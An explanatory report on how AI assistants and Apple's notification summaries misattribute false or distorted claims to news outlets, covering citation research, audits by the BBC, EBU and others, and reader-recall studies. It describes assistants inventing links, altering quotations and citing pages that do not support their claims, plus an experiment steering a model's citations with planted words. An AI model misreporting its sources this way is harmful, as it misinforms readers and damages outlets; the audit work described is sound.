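# When AI assistants misreport the news and cite a real outlet: effects on readers' trust and memory

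## How an assistant's error comes to carry a news outlet's name

Many people now get some of their news by asking an AI *assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results. Assistants write replies in their own words and usually name or link to their sources. The news organisation that an assistant names or links to as the source of a claim is the *cited outlet*. Sometimes an assistant makes a *misattributed AI error*, in which it credits a false or distorted claim to an outlet that never published it, or that published something importantly different.

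Such an error may leave the reader believing something untrue, and it may damage the outlet's reputation because of a sentence that none of its journalists wrote.

### From question to cited answer

An assistant with access to the web begins with a search, often rewriting the user's question first. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look over the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. Google's version, called query fan-out, turns a question about a lawn full of weeds into several simultaneous searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. Errors can begin at this step, because a rewritten query that drops a date or narrows the subject will bring back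 sound articles about something slightly different.

The search system returns pages from its index, and the assistant feeds material from them to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google recommends it as a way to make answers more accurate and current, and uses its ordinary ranking systems to find the pages. But a highly ranked page can be out of date. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from four assistants for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The resulting *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes a Copilot answer that said NATO had 30 members and Sweden was not one of them, based on a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Sweden had joined in 2024 as the 32nd member.

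The model then writes new sentences using the retrieved material and what it learned in training, and it can mix the two. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope while citing a page that reported his death and Leo XIV's succession, presumably because it relied on its older training data.

A citation doesn't always show where the assistant got its claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a *correct* citation, where the page supports the sentence, from a *faithful* one, where the model used the page to produce the sentence. A model can recall an answer from training and then attach a page that happens to agree, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

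To find out what triggers a citation, van Dort and Heuss ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, twice on each simple factual question, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and checked whether the citation appeared or disappeared. The result depended a good deal on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. When the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, copying the model's internal representation of the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. By amplifying the components involved, the researchers could also restore more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which is roughly what one would expect if answering and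 citing rely on partly separate mechanisms.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the same question from outside the model. They gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and recorded which passage it cited. Then they added four words from the model's answer to the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After they added the words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third set, and 3% on questions drawn from the wider web.

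Those figures measure how often the models fall for a decoy, not how often ordinary citations are wrong, and both models are far smaller than the ones behind the commercial assistants. Still, the figures help explain how an assistant can cite a news article for something it never reported, if the article is about the right people and uses roughly the right words.

Readers see the source's name whether or not they open its page. The name may appear in the text of the answer, in a link, or in a preview. For example, one illustration in Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* shows a pop-up with the title of a passport page and the name of the US State Department.

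### Four kinds of misattributed error

In what seems to be the most common case, the article exists and the link works, but the answer changes what the article reported. In an answer about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, her successor as leader of the National Rally party, lacked "experience". The evaluator from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the source had suggested a lack of "preparation", which is a different criticism. In an answer about bird flu, ChatGPT credited the BBC with a statement about orders to keep poultry indoors in Shropshire and parts of Dorset. The BBC's evaluator found that Shropshire had no such order at the time and that the cited article did not contain the statement. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, the site of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that according to 1tv.ge he had not given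 one.

Readers take quotation marks as a guarantee of exact wording. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* says that a quotation, whole or partial, should match the words in the cited source exactly. An assistant can fail this standard by changing the words, making them up, or attributing real words to the wrong person. Any of these errors may harm the speaker as well as the news outlet.

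Assistants also credit claims to the wrong outlet. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, describes Gemini's answer to the Musk question, which cited a satirical Radio France segment as its source but linked to a YouTube video from *The Telegraph*. Syndication causes a less obvious form of the same mistake, since many newspapers reprint agency copy and an assistant may credit the newspaper instead of the agency, or the reverse.

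Finally, an assistant can invent the article it cites. When asked whether Turkey is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia entry on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name. A newspaper cited this way would have difficulty defending itself because it would have no original article to compare with the invented one.

The NATO answer was false, but it belongs to none of these groups because the CBC article did state it. It is a *supported claim*, meaning one that the cited page contains, whether or not it is true. Copilot's error was choosing an old page, and CBC cannot say that Copilot attributed to it something it had not published.

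Some of these errors are also easier for readers to catch than others. Clicking a dead link reveals the problem immediately, but readers would notice "experience" in place of "preparation" only by comparing the answer with the source line by line.

### Apple's false BBC headline

The best-known case involved Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple launched in the UK in December 2024. One feature rewrites several recent notifications from an app as a single alert on the iPhone's lock screen. It is an assistant only in a loose sense, because nobody asks it a question. But it shows the rewriting step on its own, without a search and with the outlet's name already attached.

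That week some iPhone owners saw an alert that appeared to come from BBC News and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The alert's two other items, on Syria and on a police raid in South Korea, were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, so a reader who checked the alert against the day's other news would have found most of it correct. According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, the only sign of Apple's involvement was a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text.

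BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* sets the false alert beside an accurate one from the BBC, about an angry outburst by the "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione" outside a court. The model may have combined "shooting" and the name into a new event. This is a guess, but later tests make it a reasonable one. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* reports that Apple's summarising model invented an association in 15% of 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, while a Google model a third of the size did so in 6%. Headlines differ from those scenarios, but they are short and leave a lot out, and a summariser that fills gaps will sometimes fill them wrongly.

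The BBC complained at once, saying that its audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment and did not respond formally until January, when it promised an update to make clearer which text came from Apple Intelligence and noted that the feature was optional and still in beta. By then the software had also wrongly reported, under the BBC's name, that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before it began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. A screenshot from November, which the BBC could not verify, showed "Netanyahu arrested" under the name of the *New York Times*, though the newspaper had reported only an arrest warrant.

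Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group, did not think a clearer label would solve the problem. Vincent Berthier, who heads its technology desk, objected that it "just transfers the responsibility to users". Later in January, Apple went further, suspending the summaries for news and entertainment apps and putting those for other apps in italics, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

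Apple began lifting the suspension in July 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users who were offered the feature saw a new warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The general release followed that autumn, with a footer on each news summary crediting Apple Intelligence. A month later, Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that he had found no reports of new problems and could not recall seeing an error himself, though he used to see about one a week.

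That is encouraging but weak evidence. The Mangione headline caused an uproar because it was completely false and concerned one of the most closely watched criminal cases in the world. A summary that only shifted a headline's meaning might draw no complaints.

### From a wrong answer to a harmed reader or outlet

Several things have to happen before an error like this does lasting damage:

1. The answer misstates its source.
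2. The reader registers which outlet it names.
3. The reader believes the claim or doubts it.
4. The reader notices the error, then or later, or never does.
5. A reader who has noticed blames someone: the outlet, the assistant, or both.
6. Some time afterwards the reader remembers the claim, the source, both or neither.

This process can stop at any step. A reader who didn't notice the words "BBC News" probably trusts the BBC as much as before, whatever they now believe about Mangione.

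Suppose two people see the BBC's name on a false news alert. One believes the alert because it carries that name, and never hears otherwise. She is misinformed but thinks no worse of the BBC. The other has been following the case, sees that the headline is wrong, and concludes that the BBC made a mistake. He isn't misled about the case, but he now thinks less of the BBC. This kind of error tends to misinform some readers and damage the outlet's reputation with others, because a reader has to think there was a mistake before blaming the outlet for it. When the outlet's name makes a false headline more convincing, fewer readers will recognize the error and be able to blame the outlet.

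The split is not perfect, because someone can believe the headline on Friday, learn on Saturday that it is false, and only then blame the BBC. Readers who notice that the claim is false can blame Apple instead of the BBC if they also notice that a machine wrote it. Otherwise they have every reason to blame the BBC, and Apple's small icon made that mistake easy. Someone who already dislikes the BBC may dismiss the alert as another typical BBC failing without checking anything.

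How many readers are misinformed and how many are aggrieved depends largely on how many check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Richard Reeves (2026) of the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users surveyed say they click through to the links. The share who would catch a changed word is likely smaller still, because people can click without checking and may overstate in surveys how often they click. Subtle distortions should therefore leave far more readers misinformed than aggrieved, though for a glaring falsehood about a famous person it could easily be the other way round. Editors who judge the problem by complaints hear only from people who noticed an error.

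### Trust in the outlet, in the news and in the assistant

Those who commented on the Apple case disagreed about whose reputation was at stake. The BBC worried about its own, while Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, worried about journalism as a whole. He told BBC News, "Trust in news is low enough already." Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy at City University in London, thought the mistake looked embarrassing for Apple.

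A reader's trust in one outlet, in news generally and in the assistant can change independently. A reader who decides that the BBC has become careless may simply switch to Sky News, which hurts the BBC but not the news business as a whole. One who decides that headlines can no longer be believed trusts every newsroom less, including those that no assistant has ever misquoted. One who blames Apple may trust the BBC exactly as before. A survey only about "the news" or only about AI will miss the first reader's loss of trust in the BBC.

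Blame means holding someone responsible for an error. People can do that without any lasting loss of trust, for example when a reliable friend gets one story wrong.

Trust in the outlet and trust in the assistant's answer seem to be connected. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, draws on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP. Trust in the answer was above 90% where people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% where they felt neutral about it, and around 10% where they completely distrusted it. Publishers have an interest in showing that AI companies depend on them, and the pattern is only a correlation. People who trust most things would produce some of this pattern even if the outlet's name had no effect. If part of the effect is real, a false claim under the BBC's name will persuade more people than the same claim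 under the name of an outlet they feel neutral about. Finding out whether the false claim also harms the BBC would require measuring trust in the BBC itself, among people who saw the error and people who did not.

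## Checking an answer against the source it cites

To show that an assistant has misstated a source, someone has to open the cited page and compare it with the answer. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the main report of the 22-broadcaster study, reports that this could take journalists several hours for a single answer. Newsrooms, academics and companies have still checked thousands of answers since early 2025. The share they found faulty ranges from about one in ten to about four in five, depending on the audit. Much of that gap exists because the auditors counted different things as faults.

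### Truth and support are separate tests

In a test by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope. It added that he was elected in March 2013 and was the first Latin American and first Jesuit pope, and for these details it linked to Wikipedia's article about Yle.

A checker has to ask whether each sentence is true and whether the cited page states it. The sentence about the current pope fails both tests. The sentence about his election is true but unsupported, because the cited page, Wikipedia's article on a Finnish broadcaster, doesn't cover papal elections. Copilot's answer about NATO was false but supported by CBC's old article.

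Checking only whether an answer is true would miss the problem with the sentence about the election, which its source doesn't support. The NATO answer does match its source but is false, so readers who want to know how many countries are in NATO need to check whether the number is correct. An outlet that wants to know whether an assistant has misrepresented it needs to check whether its article supports the answer.

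A sentence can pass both checks and still mislead. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The cited source contained both numbers, but the scientists had enough data to investigate only 29 of the events. They found an effect in 86% of the cases they could study, while a reader of ChatGPT's sentence would infer 11%. For this reason, the EBU's raters judged context separately from accuracy.

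### Running an audit

An auditor chooses questions, collects answers, splits them into claims, compares each claim with the page it cites, rates how serious the problems are, and checks whether other raters would agree.

The EBU and the BBC started with questions people had typed into search boxes, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They kept the 30 questions for which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could cite, regardless of difficulty. Other auditors start with an article and write questions about its details. This makes the answers easier to mark, but few people would ask such questions.

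Each question should go into a new chat, so that earlier exchanges cannot influence the answer. The auditor saves the text, the links and the date, because a rater has to judge the answer by the facts of that day. Asking once may not be enough. Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

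Scoring individual claims gives a very different result from scoring whole answers. Oumi, an AI company that studied Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*, judged that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, but that only 39% of whole answers were both correct and fully supported. If one claim in three lacks support and the unsupported claims are distributed at random, an answer with three claims will be fully supported only 30% of the time. Long answers therefore look worse than short ones when an auditor scores each answer as a unit, as the EBU did.

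An auditor comparing an answer with the page it cites can use the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* as a coding sheet. It lists 38 kinds of failure in seven groups: accuracy, direct quotations, context, the line between opinion and fact, editorialising, sourcing, and operational problems such as refusals and overconfidence. After finding the right passage, the auditor also has to check who made the statement and how firmly. Copilot, for example, reported that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles and credited the finding to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news site of the German broadcaster ZDF. The finding was real, but it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

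Sometimes it is hard to judge whether a cited page supports an answer. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Auditors should write down beforehand whether a page that contradicts itself counts as support.

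Rating an error's severity takes more judgement. The EBU's raters could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know", and an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Perplexity attributed the phrase "drastic pay reductions" to Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, who had said "savage pay cuts". One rater might call the change minor because readers still get the gist, while another might disagree because Graham never said those words.

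Because raters differ in this way, an auditor should have several of them judge the same answers and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure. Two people who each flag a fifth of the answers at random will agree on 68% of them, mostly because both let the same answers pass. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

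If those two people agreed on 84% of answers, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The EBU report gives no such statistic. Its 271 journalists worked from written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant problems, and project teams then reviewed every significant issue to make sure the evidence was clear. That review would catch false alarms but would do less to find errors a journalist had missed.

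### The audits of 2025

The BBC published the first of the large audits in February 2025. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that the BBC opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject reviewed 362 answers and found significant issues in 51%. One of these, from Gemini, included the false claim that the National Health Service recommends that smokers use methods other than vaping to quit. The NHS does recommend vaping for that purpose.

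The BBC also reported factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content (the German broadcaster DW makes this base clear), and found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited article. People often cite these figures together with the 51%, but only the 51% is a share of all answers.

In March the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested attribution by itself. Its researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Across 1,600 queries, when the tools couldn't answer accurately, they seldom declined and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Columbia Journalism Review's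 *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* also reports that tools invented links and cited syndicated copies instead of originals, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citation. Hardly anyone uses a search tool this way, so the test provides little evidence of how often ordinary readers meet such errors. But it shows that the tools could fail to name the right publisher even when they had its exact words and didn't have to summarise them.

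The EBU and the BBC collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using the free versions of the same four assistants. Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 81% had some issue and 45% had a significant one. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Nearly all of that difference came from sourcing, where Gemini failed in 72% of answers and the others in 15% to 24%. All four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so someone who switched from Gemini to Perplexity in the summer of 2025 would have got much better sourcing but about as many factual errors.

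The answers the BBC evaluated improved between the two rounds. The share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The share with accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, chance could explain that drop.

These rates are for products that have since changed. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model that produced the answers from the free version of ChatGPT, by the time the EBU published its report.

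### The figures from 2026

Oumi ran the same 4,326 factual questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

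The support figures need careful interpretation. Oumi used AI judges, and the one that assessed support was its own, a more advanced version of a model it promotes in its account of the study. Oumi checked that judge by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. It compared each answer only with the passage that Google's link pointed to, so a claim that appeared further down the page would have counted as unsupported. A single unsupported detail was enough to fail an otherwise sound answer.

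Google mainly objected to the questions, which came from SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions built by OpenAI. Google said the set contained mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. This addresses the mistakes but not whether the questions resemble real searches. The *New York Times* calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that Google gets everyday searches wrong as often as it does these questions, though many everyday searches are surely easier.

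Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested AI models on fresh news. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, their program gathered stories from six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had an AI model write multiple-choice questions about details in them. Six models with web search answered the questions the same day. Their accuracy averaged 88.1% across 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

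Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the team repeated the test on one day's questions without the options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, though the strongest models lost less. Three AI graders marked those free answers and agreed unanimously on 805 of 850, with a kappa of 0.915. Agreement was lower when three AI judges sorted the errors from the main test by cause. They were unanimous only 54.5% of the time.

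Still, the causes of these errors matter a great deal to an outlet. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the model had not found relevant material. In another 33%, it had found a different source with different details and reported it faithfully. For example, one question was based on a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but the models found English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. Such an answer is wrong according to the BBC's article, but the source it cites supports it, so that outlet has no reason to complain. Only 49 errors (3.3%) came from misreading a source the model had correctly found.

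When an assistant does misread a source, its answer can contradict that source. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can’t control AI answers. They can’t ignore them either*, several chatbots confirmed a false report that Iran had attacked a Pakistani-flagged oil tanker, citing an article from the fact-checking site Snopes that had debunked it. In Oumi's test, Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

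A high number of links doesn't indicate a reliable assistant either. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six models for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of answers, and ranked third. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy, although with only six models, a correlation would have to be very strong to be significant.

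Tests from the second half of 2026 had mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week of August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and other false claims both before and after its fact-checkers had written about them, so a published correction did not always fix the answer. In Full Fact's ten-week benchmark, many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. They were also inconsistent in how openly they attributed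 claims to sources.

### How much the rates depend on the auditors

In the EBU study, journalists judged how assistants had treated their own organisations' work. They are more likely than outsiders to notice a subtly changed word. But the broadcasters are also in a dispute with AI companies, because they want more control over how those companies use their articles. On the same day as the study, the BBC published a survey with Ipsos about whom readers blame for errors. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, which protects against bias against one company but not against a general dislike of seeing one's reporting rewritten by a machine.

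The results varied widely between broadcasters. Using the same 30 core questions, one found significant issues in 26% of answers and another in 67%. Each evaluation covered only about 120 answers, so chance could shift a rate by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the difference. The assistants may have been much worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been much stricter. The EBU could have separated these explanations by having every newsroom also rate the same set of translated answers.

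The choice of questions matters at least as much. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An auditor could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix of questions. The EBU had to settle its questions well in advance, which probably lowered the rates, since assistants struggle most with developing stories.

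Questions can also contain mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of questions about real news. For example, a BBC article had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind the plan. A model that answers "53%" without correcting the attribution has endorsed the user's mistake. On such questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. The test used 100 English-language questions per model, written to deceive, so it cannot give the error rate for ordinary use. But people do misremember who said what, and an audit that uses only well-formed questions will miss how models respond to such mistakes.

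The wording of the request may also have caused some of the errors. The EBU's raters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to NPR" and then linked to a different source or gave no link. The raters found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the instruction prompted these claims, so a reader who asks about the news without it might see fewer of them.

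### What share is misattribution proper

In the October 2025 study, 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. The press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents this as the rate of misrepresentation, but many of those issues did not misrepresent any outlet's reporting.

The difference is greatest for sourcing. The toolkit lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure, but only five necessarily involve a false statement or implication about what an outlet has published: a cited page that lacks the claim, an invented link, a false statement that the outlet has not covered the subject, an unsupported "according to", and agency copy credited to the wrong organisation. The other nine include paywalled pages, partisan sites, irrelevant links and no links at all. For example, an answer VRT received about the renaming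 of the Gulf of Mexico had nine links, including one to a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak, which is annoying for the reader but does not harm VRT.

Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers, and it accounted for 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Without Gemini, 18% of answers would have had such issues, instead of 31%.

A follow-up question in the study gives a better measure of misattribution. When raters found a significant inaccuracy, they also recorded whether it involved their own organisation's content. Of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to a broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy, including inaccurate quotations. That is about 330 answers, or 12% of all 2,709.

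The table below uses the published counts to compare assistants. The last two rows exclude quotations, and the last row covers only answers that used the broadcaster's content.

| Significant issues, May–June 2025 | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Inaccurate use of the broadcaster's content | 13% | 14% | 12% | 13% |

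Gemini's poor reputation comes from problems with its links. It was no worse than the other assistants at reporting what broadcasters had published, although it had the most trouble with quotations.

The 12% excludes some answers that an outlet would reasonably call misattribution. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" accused Viktor Orbán of undermining democratic institutions, presenting Sweden's public broadcaster as a political opponent of Hungary's then prime minister. The raters counted 107 answers that presented opinions as facts in connection with the broadcaster's content, and 141 that added significant editorialising to it. Adding these to the inaccurate answers would give 21% of all answers if none were counted twice. Some must have been, so the true share in that study lies between 12% and 21%. Neither figure includes errors that the assistants credited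 to other news organisations.

The Stanford-led audit by Suzgun and colleagues suggests a much lower rate for newer models. Adding the 49 misreadings to the cases where a model overrode its evidence, attached a fact to the wrong person or organisation, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" gives 262 errors, or about 2% of the 12,600 answers. But a multiple-choice question asks for one fact and leaves little room for embellishment, and the researchers did not test whether each link supported its answer. For assistants writing several paragraphs in early 2026, the rate was probably between that 2% and the previous year's 12%.

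An outlet's exposure also depends on how often assistants cite it. Every question in the Stanford-led test came from a BBC story, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and some companies may have respected those restrictions more than others. An editor who wants a figure for one newspaper should therefore ask readers' real questions without telling the assistant which source to use, count the answers that name the newspaper, and check those answers against its articles.

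## Finding out whether readers register the cited outlet

An audit can show how often an assistant misquotes a newspaper, but the newspaper's reputation is at risk only among readers who notice its name. The name may be part of a sentence in the reply, a small label beside the sentence, or text that appears only when the reader hovers over a citation number. Someone who just wants to know how many countries are in NATO has little reason to look at any of these.

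Surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, indicate how many people have the chance to notice a cited outlet. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, and that 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Far fewer people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9%, and 65% never do. Some people also see the summaries but don't read them. *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (Pew Research Center) reports that in February 2026, 60% of adults said they ever read them, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure.

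### Measuring what readers notice

The most direct method is a recall test. After people read an answer, a researcher asks which outlet it cited, and either leaves a blank or offers a list of names. Guessing inflates the results, because a British reader who remembers nothing can write "BBC" and will often be right. If c is the share of readers who give the correct name, and g is the share who would get it by guessing, then

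share who registered the name = (c − g) / (1 − g)

If 40% of readers name the BBC, and 20% of those who didn't register the name would guess it, then only 25% registered it. A researcher can estimate the guessing rate by showing a similar group the same answer with no source and asking where they think it came from.

A test given straight after reading mostly measures what people noticed, while one given a day later also measures what they have forgotten. Testing the same people twice doesn't work well, because the first question leads them to look for names.

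An eye tracker, usually an infrared camera near the screen, records where a reader looks and for how long. Unlike a recall test, it can distinguish people who never looked at the outlet's name from people who looked and forgot. But a reader can look at the words "BBC News" without taking them in, and people who know a camera is following their eyes may read more carefully than usual.

Browsing records usefully show what people do in ordinary life. A click on a source suggests that the reader wanted to know more, but it is a poor measure of whether they noticed the outlet's name, because readers can see the name and feel no need to click, or open the link without caring whose page it is.

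Researchers can also ask readers directly. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,166 adults that included a question on whether people notice the original source of the information. Such questions are limited because people can't count the source names they missed. Trends in the answers can also be ambiguous. Eddy points out that the rise in people who say they see AI summaries may mean that summaries have become more common, that people notice them more, or both.

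### Who could name the outlet after opening its article

The best evidence on whether people know whose news they are reading predates AI search summaries. In 2017 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, combined browsing records with a recall test. According to the marketing publication WARC, 6,811 British adults had agreed to install tracking software, and they answered questions 10 to 48 hours after reading a story. The software recorded which stories they opened and how they got there, so the researchers could check their answers.

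*The short-term memory of social*, Vuelio's account of the launch, reports that 81% of people who had gone straight to a news site could name it, compared with 47% of those who came from social media and 37% of those who came from a search engine. Most people did remember the platform they had come through, such as Facebook or Google, according to *UK news brands are often ignored or misremembered* on the trade site journalism.co.uk.

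Some of that difference probably comes from what people knew before they saw the page. Someone who types the BBC's address already knows the outlet. Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen (2018), in *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, controlled for demographics and media habits and still found a large advantage for direct visitors. But the result also depended on whether the outlet was the reader's main source of news, how much of the article they had read, and how interested they were in news (Nielsen, 2018, *Do people know where they get their news?*). A regular *Guardian* reader who has forgotten where a story came from will probably say the *Guardian*, and will usually be right. Such guesses may partly explain the high scores of the BBC and the *Guardian* in the 2017 study.

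Assistant users most resemble the search group, because they choose a question and take whatever source comes back. People in that group had opened the outlet's page, presumably with its name across the top, but a day or two later most couldn't name the outlet. A reader who stays inside an AI answer sees much less of the outlet, so one might expect fewer than 37% to remember it.

Still, the figure could be higher for answers that name the outlet in the text, as in "According to the BBC", because a name there is harder to miss than a logo. Apple's false alerts about Luigi Mangione displayed the BBC's name so prominently that they looked like the BBC's own work. An inexpensive experiment could settle this by showing people the same answer with the outlet's name in the text, in a link or behind a footnote number, and asking them immediately afterwards which outlet it cited.

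### How often readers open or check the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. On result pages with an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

The drop in clicking of nearly half can't all be attributed to the summaries, because Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Many people who type one or two words are looking for a particular website and would click with or without a summary. According to Reeves, the study by the publishers' trade body AOP puts the reduction in people's likelihood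 of clicking lower, at 18%.

The 1% figure is also approximate. Pew reran its participants' searches in April instead of seeing the pages as they saw them, and some summaries may have appeared or disappeared by then. It also collected only the first three links in each summary, so a click on a fourth would not have counted towards the 1%. But when a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary.

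A bigger problem for news outlets is that few of these clicks were on news links. Google produced summaries for 12,593 of the searches, and a 1% click rate gives about 126 clicks. About 5% of the links went to news sites. If people clicked on news links as readily as on others, Pew would have observed about six clicks from an AI summary to a news site. People might check news more or less often than recipes, but six clicks are too few to tell which.

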